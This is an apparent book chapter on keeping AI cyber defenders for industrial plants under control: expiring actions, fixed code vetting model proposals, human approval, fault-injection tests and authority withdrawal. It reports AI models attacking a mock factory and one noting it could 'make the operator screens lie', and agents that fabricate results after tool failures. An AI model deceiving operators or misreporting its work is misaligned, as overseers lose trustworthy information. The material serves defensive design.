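Making a defender's actions expire limits how long a mistake can last. In an earlier example, a defender mistook a backup for an attack and isolated the workstation. It then received no further readings from the workstation and grew more certain of an attack. If the isolation expired after a few minutes unless the defender had new evidence, the readings would return. The defender's growing certainty can't count as new evidence, or the defender would renew the isolation indefinitely.

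How long a block can safely last depends on the process. Cutting the link to the pumping station across town can make the tank's level rise by 1.5 millimetres a second. At that rate, a five-minute block raises the level from 3 metres to 3.45, and one renewal takes it to 3.9, so a person should approve any further renewal. The timer should run in the network switch so that the block still expires if the defender has cut its own route to the switch.

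Some actions shouldn't expire. If the defender has closed a valve and a technician is now working in the pipe behind it, reopening the valve automatically could kill the technician. In such cases, the system should call an operator when the period ends and leave the valve closed.

When readings become too old, the defender needs a fallback that doesn't depend on them. Suppose the last reading was 2 metres and the inlet may have been shut ever since. At peak demand the level falls by 3.5 millimetres a second, so after four minutes it could be too low for a restart. The defender should then lose permission to restart or isolate anything, while the PLC keeps filling the tank and the operators receive an alert. The fixed program that enforces this has to calculate a reading's age from the PLC's sequence numbers, not the server's timestamps.

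CISA recommends falling back to conventional automation or manual control when an AI system's performance drops below set thresholds. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. A manual fallback therefore requires regular practice. Operators also need a way to switch off the defender that doesn't depend on the defender itself.

### Letting the agent propose and fixed code decide

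All these limits need a program between the defender's decision and the equipment. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested such a design with language models. The model investigates an alarm and writes a report, and an ordinary program decides whether to act on it.

Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and how many database searches it may make. A prompt describes how to investigate, and a context file holds local facts, such as which services normally send data out of the network. The agent can search the logs but can't change anything. When it finishes, the fixed program checks that its last message contains a report with every required field, each of the right type, and that the requested action is in the manifest.

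A further check could confirm that the action's target appears in the logs the agent read, which would catch an invented address. Barbieri and colleagues ran this check only after the trials. Every blocked address passed, but the program would not yet have prevented the block if one had failed.

One study tested two agents on a small emulated office network. One agent looked for machines under an attacker's remote control, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. The attack imitated DarkSide, a ransomware group. Both agents could request only one action, a network block. Each of three models had six trials.

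| Model | Attack contained | Report rejected as malformed | Agent chose no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the 13 successful trials, the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, but this excludes the time the detector needed to raise the alarm.

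One trial shows why a block should be narrow. A web server was exchanging data with one outside address on two ports, one for legitimate monitoring data and the other for the attacker's commands. The agent requested a block on the attacker's port only, so monitoring continued.

Strict checking can also let an attack succeed. In the rejected Claude trial, the model wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final message, so the program did nothing and the attack succeeded. Accepting the last of the eight reports might have stopped the attack, but the model's conclusion could have changed since it wrote that report.

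The defender can also fail before it starts. Barbieri and colleagues attempted 36 runs with six models, and half never reached the agent because the providers rejected the requests. Two model names no longer worked, and a third model didn't accept one of the settings. Leaving these runs out of the results is reasonable, but a plant that relies on a hosted model would lose its defender if the provider rejected its requests, and would need to detect this and switch to its fallback.

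Barbieri and colleagues didn't test the agents without the fixed program, so the results don't show whether it made them safer. Every trial included an attack, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The study also excluded attempts to mislead the model through the logs. The system's blocks don't expire, and it has no way to require a second person's approval for shared equipment.

As with any list of permitted responses, the agent can still request one at the wrong time. In a plant, the program would also have to check the wait, the cap and the age of the readings, and the interlocks would still have to work if the program made a mistake.

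This design fits CISA's advice on network access. CISA prefers that data be sent out of the industrial network for an AI system to analyse, without giving the system a permanent route back in. If the fixed program is the only route for commands, an attacker who takes over the agent can request only what the program allows. CISA also advises logging the AI system under its own identity, so investigators can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines.

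### Letting a language model propose new limits

A language model can also propose changes to the limits themselves. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, describe this for networks of small connected devices. A learned policy at each switch chooses responses, from raising an alert to quarantining traffic. A central controller has to install the new network rules for the stronger responses, and it can handle only so many requests. Its backlog follows

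backlog next = max(0, backlog now + new requests − capacity)

If a system can handle 100 requests a second and 120 arrive each second, 1,200 are waiting after a minute, and a new rule takes effect 12 seconds late. A defender that responds to worsening traffic by adding more rules will delay its own responses further.

Fixed code prohibits the most demanding responses when the backlog is high and substitutes the closest permitted one, such as limiting a sender's traffic instead of quarantining it. A language model periodically reviews a summary of recent events and proposes changes to these limits. Other code checks that each change is within a set range and compares the old and new limits under simulated attacks. If the new limits fail any check, the old ones stay in force.

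Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues report that, in emulation on a single computer, this reduced severe overloads from 11.6 to 2.3 per cent of episodes, which is still about one in 43. They acknowledge that passing the simulated attacks doesn't guarantee safety under other conditions. It would be sensible for a waterworks to let a model propose tighter limits this way and leave any loosening to an engineer.

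### The dispute over human approval

The most contentious limit is a requirement that a person approve each action. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment without a person in the loop, "to account for safety concerns and latency limitations". "Latency" here means the AI's delay. The agencies also support this advice by warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

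CISA's other reasons are that operators know things the system doesn't, can catch its errors, and stay trained for emergencies by making decisions. The agencies also hold that people remain responsible for safety whatever tools they use. The guidance is voluntary and uses the word "limit", so it allows some automatic responses. Several companies that sell defence software contributed to it, so it isn't hostile to the security industry.

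The argument for letting defenders act without human approval is that an attack may be over before anyone responds. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, published the results of a test on 6 October 2026 in which AI models attacked a mock factory in its Virginia laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the factory had real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, along with hundreds of other devices. The models achieved all eight objectives the company set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

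The models received the network's segment boundaries but no engineering documents. They mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but much more slowly. In one test, a model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified.

A fast automated attack would often succeed before a chain of approvals was complete. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes from the first alert to get the incident commander's approval. The automated attacker had taken over the network's central accounts in six minutes.

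These figures warrant caution. Booz Allen did the 45-minute comparison for one of its own products, and Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) lists another Booz Allen product, then about to launch, that autonomously contains attacks and repairs the damage. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that the company chose the objectives and test environment and didn't name the models, and that the findings need independent replication. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary.

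The models also had to stop for a person's approval before every exploit and every physical action. It is unclear how much of the 16 minutes they spent waiting, so an attacker without this rule might have been faster. The test measured only attackers, so it provides no evidence that an autonomous defender would have stopped them, or done so without harming the process.

Attacks took much longer in another test, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with strong protection. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6. That would in principle give defenders time for many 45-minute approvals, although nobody was responding to the attacks in the test. These results show that 16 minutes isn't a universal deadline. The two tests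 can't show how much of the difference came from the network's defences, because it also had no industrial equipment and the models had a different target.

The Booz Allen test also offers some support for fixed limits. A controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. The models got around the obstacle in other cases, but the motor setting worked immediately, without having to detect an attack or wait for approval.

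### How well people supervise fast automation

Human approval only helps if the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one in time, and there is little direct evidence on whether people can do this with AI defenders. CISA warns that people can rely on AI too much and misinterpret its output, but gives no measurements. The accidents described earlier provide some indirect evidence, but they all involved conventional automation.

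People did badly when they had only seconds to act. The captain of Qantas flight 72 reacted at once but couldn't prevent the injuries, and Spanish grid operators had no time to reconnect their shunt reactors. With more time, people did things the automation couldn't. The captain identified the reliable instruments, and an operator at Turkey Point noticed the frozen displays. AWS engineers switched off the harmful failover, but nearly three hours after monitoring had detected the problem.

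These cases were recorded because something went wrong, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. They do suggest that a person is a poor last check on an action that causes harm within seconds, but a better judge of whether a longer series of actions makes sense.

Frequent approval requests make the operator's job harder. The detector in the earlier example would produce about 2,000 needless restart proposals for every attack. If the operator approves them all, the approval step provides no protection. An operator who has learned to reject them all will probably also reject the one prompted by a real attack. Fixed limits and better detection have to remove most of these requests before human approval can be useful.

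An approver also needs information that the attacker doesn't control. In the Booz Allen test, a model replaced the control room's display with its own and noted that it could "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review observes that the model inferred this ability and that no operator was deceived by false measurements. But if the tank's operator approves a restart based on the same forged level that misled the defender, the approval adds no protection. The operator could check the level independently by using the separate flow meter or looking into the tank.

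### Requiring approval for some actions only

Several proposals would have people approve some of an autonomous defender's actions but not all. Booz Allen suggested in a March 2026 report that organisations agree in advance on responses such as isolating machines, blocking traffic and revoking access, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*. Software would carry out these responses automatically within defined thresholds, while people would handle complex investigations and decide how much operational risk to accept.

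In a plant, isolating a machine can stop a pump. Prior approval of isolation is therefore too broad unless its thresholds cover the state of the process, such as the water level, as well as the strength of the evidence.

Another option is to require approval only for irreversible actions. This is a good principle if "irreversible" describes the effect on the process rather than the command itself. For example, the defender can't stop a PLC restart halfway, but with the tank at 3 metres, the restart's effect on it disappears within minutes.

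The defender can also act before an operator approves. For example, it can block a sender for five minutes while an operator decides whether to extend the block. If nobody responds, the block ends. This gives the operator time to think while keeping the attacker out, but it suits only actions that do no lasting harm in those five minutes.

For the tank, these ideas could lead to the following division:

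| Response | Automatic | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Notify operators, take extra readings | Always | Never |
| Block one sender's changes to settings | For 5 minutes, renewable once | Any further renewal |
| Restart the PLC | Once, with the level above 2.6 m | A second restart, or any restart between 1.2 and 2.6 m |
| Reload the PLC's program, shut the inlet for repairs | Never | Always |

The limit of 2.6 metres comes from the earlier calculation. Above that level, the tank holds enough to last through a failed restart, the six-minute wait and a second restart, even at peak demand.

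Below that level, the time available for approval depends on how soon the tank will reach its lower limit. Suppose an attacker has shut the inlet and the level is 2.2 metres at peak demand. The restart has to begin within about five minutes to finish before the tank reaches that limit. A shift operator who can answer in one minute has enough time, but a 45-minute approval chain would take too long. The waterworks could therefore keep human approval and still respond in time by letting the shift operator approve the restart.

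It also has to decide what happens if that person doesn't answer. Doing nothing is the right default when the only evidence is an alarm, because the alarm is probably false. But if the independent flow meter confirms that the inlet is shut while the tank is draining, waiting will leave the town short of water. The fixed program could then allow one restart shortly before the five minutes run out.

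## Testing the loop before use and monitoring it in service

The limits on the tank's defender depend on figures that could be wrong. The six-minute wait, for instance, assumes that a restart never takes longer than 45 seconds and that the inlet delivers 80 litres a second. Tests have to check figures like these, as well as what the defender does when its feedback is late, missing or false.

### From simulation to limited authority

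CISA advises operators to start with low-fidelity tests, which are quick to repeat, and then use more realistic equipment outside production, including real controllers. The AI system should be tested in production only after that. It makes sense to test a defender in production in two steps, first letting it observe without authority to act and then giving it authority over a few actions.

| Stage | What it can reveal about feedback | What it can't reveal |
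|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors that appear once in thousands of runs | Any delay or fault that nobody put into the simulator |
| Emulated network | Late alarms, resent messages and lost commands in real software | How long real PLCs, switches and valves take |
| Real controllers, simulated plant | Real scan cycles and restart times, and what the outputs do at power-up | Sticking valves, drifting sensors and the habits of the staff |
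| Observation without authority | The real plant's readings, false alarms and maintenance work | How the defender's own actions change its readings |
| Limited authority | The whole loop, for the permitted actions | Rare conditions and the effects of all other actions |

A defender that does well at one stage of testing may do worse than others at the next. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained two defenders in a simulator and tested them against an automated attacker on 37 virtual machines. One had trained with perfect alarms, the other with 1 per cent rates of false and missed alarms. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes an earlier simulator test without such errors, in which the defender trained with errors scored worse than both the other defender and a fixed rule. On the virtual machines,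 it did better than both.

The table gives the average cost of a two-hour episode against an attacker who took the direct route. The cost covers both the machines the attacker got into and the machines the defender disconnected.

| Defender | No simulated office workers | With simulated office workers |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Learned, trained with alarm errors | 3,214 | 5,812 |
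| Fixed rule that responds to every alarm | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Learned, trained with perfect alarms | 6,307 | 13,205 |

The office workers roughly doubled the penalties of all three active defenders, mostly because the workers' ordinary activity set off false alarms. Doing nothing led to a lower penalty in every case, partly because the scoring penalized disconnections heavily. Against an attacker who explored more of the network, however, the defender trained with errors had a penalty of 8,597, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing. Though the sample is tiny, two people with experience in log analysis did far better against the same attacker, averaging 2,875.

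The virtual machines also produced a fault that simulators tend to leave out. The test software recorded a machine as disconnected as soon as it sent the command to disconnect it, but sometimes an alarm about that machine arrived afterwards, because the alarm was late or the command had been lost.

Recording an autonomous defender's actions without carrying them out is an easy test that can expose a hopeless design in minutes. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini this way by connecting it to the raw security logs of a live test network during an attack. Of the 469 actions it issued, 3.8 per cent were correct and 313 were attempts to isolate the defender's own machine. When other software first condensed the logs into a short list of suspicious accounts and certificates, the same model issued four actions in seven minutes, all correct. A stronger model, Claude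 Sonnet 4.6, did no better on raw logs. All 20 of its sampled responses were wrong, and 11 would have isolated the engineering workstation for the industrial equipment.

The count of 469 also shows a weakness of this stage. With real authority, the defender would have cut itself off within its first few actions. Observation can exaggerate how often a defender repeats itself, because its actions aren't carried out and so the evidence doesn't change. It can also hide repetition, because the PLC never restarts and so never produces the silence and alarms that a restart causes. Engineers can fill part of this gap by restarting the PLC themselves, as they would to measure the alarm gain.

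For BALLAST, the system that changes network addresses, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues propose two weeks of observation, then two weeks of changes at half the usual frequency with a doubled safety margin. To pass the second phase, BALLAST must make 5,000 changes without a violation, and a single violation returns the plant to fixed addresses. Nobody has yet tried this at a plant. The schedule also looks too tight, because even at the shortest permitted interval of four minutes, two weeks allow only 5,040 changes, and the shield normally rejects about one in ten.

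Fixed periods can also miss unusual events. If an event happens at random about once a month, a two-week window misses it 63 per cent of the time. It would be better to list the events that the defender must have encountered, such as a pump repair, an open hydrant and a nightly backup, and to stage any that don't happen by themselves.

### Seven faults to inject

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose. An STPA lists the circumstances in which each action is unsafe, so it is a good source of test cases. The tests below use the tank's limits from the previous section and should begin on real controllers with a simulated tank.

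| Fault | How to cause it | Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Hold back level readings for 60 seconds while the tank drains | True level when an automatic restart begins | Never below 2.6 m |
| Frozen reading | Repeat 3.00 m with new timestamps while the inlet is shut | Time until the defender marks the level as unknown | At most 40 seconds, with no restart before then |
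| Missing readings | Drop every level reading for five minutes | The value recorded for the gap, and any actions | "No data" and never zero; no restart or isolation after four minutes |
| Repeated reading | Deliver the same traffic spike ten times | Belief that there is an attacker | Same after the tenth copy as after the first |
| Reordered readings | Shuffle two minutes of readings | Final estimates of the level and the attacker | Same as with the correct order |
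| Failed action reported as successful | Return a restart receipt but block the restart | Time until the defender records a failure | At most 60 seconds, then a call to the operator and no second restart |
| Alarms during the defender's own action | Let it restart the PLC; in half the trials, also attack a display host | Repeat restarts, and responses to the attack | No repeats in 50 trials; responds to the attack as often as it does without a restart |

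At peak demand the level falls by 3.5 millimetres a second, or 21 centimetres in the 60 seconds of added delay. A defender that applied the 2.6-metre limit without correcting the reading for the delay would begin its restart when the actual level was 2.39 metres, and fail. If the defender passes, the testers should lengthen the delay until it fails. The safety margin is the difference between that delay and the longest one measured at the plant.

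A failed restart is hard to detect because water flows into the tank both after a completed restart and when the restart never happened. To confirm a restart, the defender has to find that the flow stopped and then resumed. This check doesn't work if the inlet was already shut when the test began, so the defender then needs some other sign, such as a counter in the PLC that goes up at each start.

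The last test includes a real attack because a defender could otherwise pass by ignoring every alarm during a restart.

### What published fault tests have found

The published tests of language-model agents mostly involve general computing tasks, not plants, but they suggest which faults deserve the most trials. Mazumder (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded the answers that agents got from their software tools, then reran the agents with one answer altered to introduce one of 12 kinds of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Letting the weakest agent retry raised its success after timeouts from as low as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. With out-of-date data it succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whatever remedy Mazumder tried. This is to be expected, since asking a server again for a frozen water level returns the same level.

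*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern across nine kinds of fault and 30 tasks. Agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and in 6 to 26 per cent they confidently gave a result they had never obtained. Partial data caused the most fabrication, with up to 38 per cent of answers made up, but when a tool refused outright, the agent usually admitted failure. A defender that handles a dead sensor well could still fail badly when a sensor sends only part of its data.

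Test equipment can also fail to apply the delay that testers set. *Alpha* (2026), a study of robot arms controlled by language models, tried to delay the camera images by about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. All three settings produced the same position error of 2.5 centimetres, because the store of old images didn't go back far enough. Anyone who trusted the settings would have concluded that nearly tripling the delay made no difference. Testers should measure how old the readings are when they reach the defender.

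Some faults that testers try to introduce never occur. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71 per cent of its trials, and the study excluded 226 of 1,920 trials because no fault had occurred. Counting those trials as passes would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent had different information. Suppose a defender restarts the PLC because of a frozen level reading that a flow reading contradicts. If the flow reading arrived before the restart, the defender ignored good evidence, but if it arrived afterwards, the remedy is a faster flow meter. Testers therefore have to record what information had reached the defender when it acted.

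Testers comparing two versions of a defender should expose both to the same faults at the same moments, as was done with the agents in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026). Otherwise one version may do better only because it faced easier conditions.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a defender fails in a fraction *p* of runs, independently each time. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

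*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 50 the bound is 5.8 per cent, the figure Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues give for BALLAST's 50 runs without a violation. A system that broke its limits in 5.8 per cent of runs would still complete 50 runs without a violation one time in 20. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

The table shows what longer series of BALLAST's half-hour runs would establish.

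| Clean runs | Upper bound per run | Time tested | Failure rate still possible in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 hours | Nearly three a day |
| 299 | 1% | 6 days | One every two days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 62 days | One every three weeks |

To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once a year, the defender would need to run for about three years without one. The proposed 5,000 address changes without a violation would show only that violations occur in at most 0.06 per cent of changes. At BALLAST's usual rate of 22.5 changes an hour, that still allows up to about 118 violations a year.

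One failure during the test raises the number of runs needed for the 1 per cent bound from 299 to 473. If engineers repair the fault, they should restart the count, since none of the earlier runs tested the repaired defender.

Comparisons also need many runs. BALLAST had no violations in 50 runs, while the earlier learned method had five. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would still occur 5.6 per cent of the time, according to a standard test. This suggests that BALLAST is safer but does not establish it.

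These bounds hold only for conditions like those in the test. BALLAST's 50 clean runs, for example, used an up-to-date model of the equipment. Running a simulator 299 times with the same random seed amounts to one run, so the starting level, the demand and the timing of faults all have to vary. The policy tested also has to be the one the plant will use, because two policies trained by the same method can behave differently. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* recommends training several times with different seeds, which is the right way to judge a training method but doesn't replace testing the chosen policy.

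The calculation's biggest weakness is that it assumes conditions arise by chance. An attacker who finds the one condition in a thousand that makes the defender fail can create it every day. No number of clean runs rules this out, so the tank still needs its float switches, and the testers need someone who tries to make the defender do harm.

### When to withdraw authority

Since testing can't find every problem, the plant has to keep checking the defender in service and take away its authority when the loop starts to go wrong. These are example triggers for the tank.

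| Measure | Trigger | What the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the level reading | Over 60 seconds, the longest delay it passed in testing | Restarts without approval |
| Repeated actions | Two restarts of one PLC within an hour | Restarts without approval, until an engineer finds the cause |
| Reversals | It blocks and unblocks one sender three times in an hour | Authority over that sender |
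| Alarms soon after actions | Another alarm-triggered action within ten minutes of at least 10 of the last 50 | Everything except notifying operators |
| Disagreement between independent measurements | The level and the flow meters differ by more than 3 cm of water over two minutes | Every action that depends on the level |

Repeated actions are a warning sign even when the defender has correctly identified the attack. In one test by Boboila and colleagues, an attacker with a stolen password logged back in after every eviction. The rule-based defender had no memory of what it had already tried, so it kept ending the session and would have continued indefinitely. When the researchers added a language model with a record of past actions, the defender restricted the stolen account instead.

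Reversals suggest that the defender's evidence is unstable, as with the AWS health checker that kept removing healthy servers and putting them back. The threshold for alarms after actions comes from the tests. If no more than 6 per cent of actions lead to another alarm, 10 or more out of 50 actions would do so by chance less than once in 1,000 checks. The 3-centimetre threshold is larger than instrument error can explain, because flow meters accurate to 1 per cent and a level sensor accurate to 5 millimetres should agree within 2 centimetres over two minutes.

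A separate fixed program should apply these triggers, and only a person should restore the defender's authority. If restoration were automatic, the defender could lose and regain authority every few minutes, adding another oscillation for the operators to manage.

Some problems develop too slowly to set off any of these triggers. When Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested BALLAST with an outdated pump model, detection of an attacker's probes fell from 94.2 to 91.8 per cent at a 5 per cent error, before any violation occurred, and to 87.5 per cent at a 10 per cent error, which caused a violation. A monthly test with harmless probes might have given a warning before any harm. CISA suggests statistical checks for outliers in an AI system's output, and a monthly chart of the defender's actions and rejected proposals would be an easy first step.

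Changes to the plant can also make earlier tests irrelevant. *ARENA* (2026) points out that a defender validated in one environment can lose ability in another, and separates four causes: a changed log format, names that the agent can no longer match to machines, too few permitted searches, and a misread policy. A routine update to the detector could change the log format. After any such update, or a new version of the language model, the defender should return to observation and repeat the fault tests before it regains its authority.

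### What to log

After an accident, investigators need to establish the sequence of what happened in the process, what data the defender received and what it did. It is still unclear from the two accounts of the Hatch shutdown which system misread the missing data, which a record of what each program had received would have shown.

CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. For the tank's defender, that means at least:

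- each reading's value, sequence number, time of measurement and time of arrival, and which clock supplied each time;
- the defender's belief before and after each reading, including the readings it rejected;
- every decision, including decisions to do nothing, with the version of the policy, the rules or the language model and its full prompt;
- the verdict of the fixed program on each proposal, and the state of its timers and caps at that moment;
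- the command, the receipt and the independent evidence that the action took effect, as three separate entries;
- who approved or refused an action, and what their screen displayed.

The most important data to log for each reading are the time it was taken and the time it arrived. If the log contains only arrival times, a restart based on a two-minute-old level reading looks the same as one based on a current reading.

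Logging should also sample more often than the defender does. Boboila and colleagues note that the defender's observations miss an event that begins and ends between two of its checks. A separate recorder that reads the sensors every second could still catch it. Recording seven signals every second, at 200 bytes each, takes up about 120 megabytes a day, so storage is not an obstacle. The recorder needs its own network link and should accept new entries but no deletions, so that neither an attacker nor the defender, when it isolates a network segment, can destroy the evidence.

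With a complete log, engineers can feed the recorded readings back into a copy of the defender and change one reading at a time, much as Mazumder's tool does with agents. If the second restart disappears when they correct the age of one level reading, they have probably found the cause. One replay per change is enough for a policy that always gives the same action for the same input, but a language model may need dozens.
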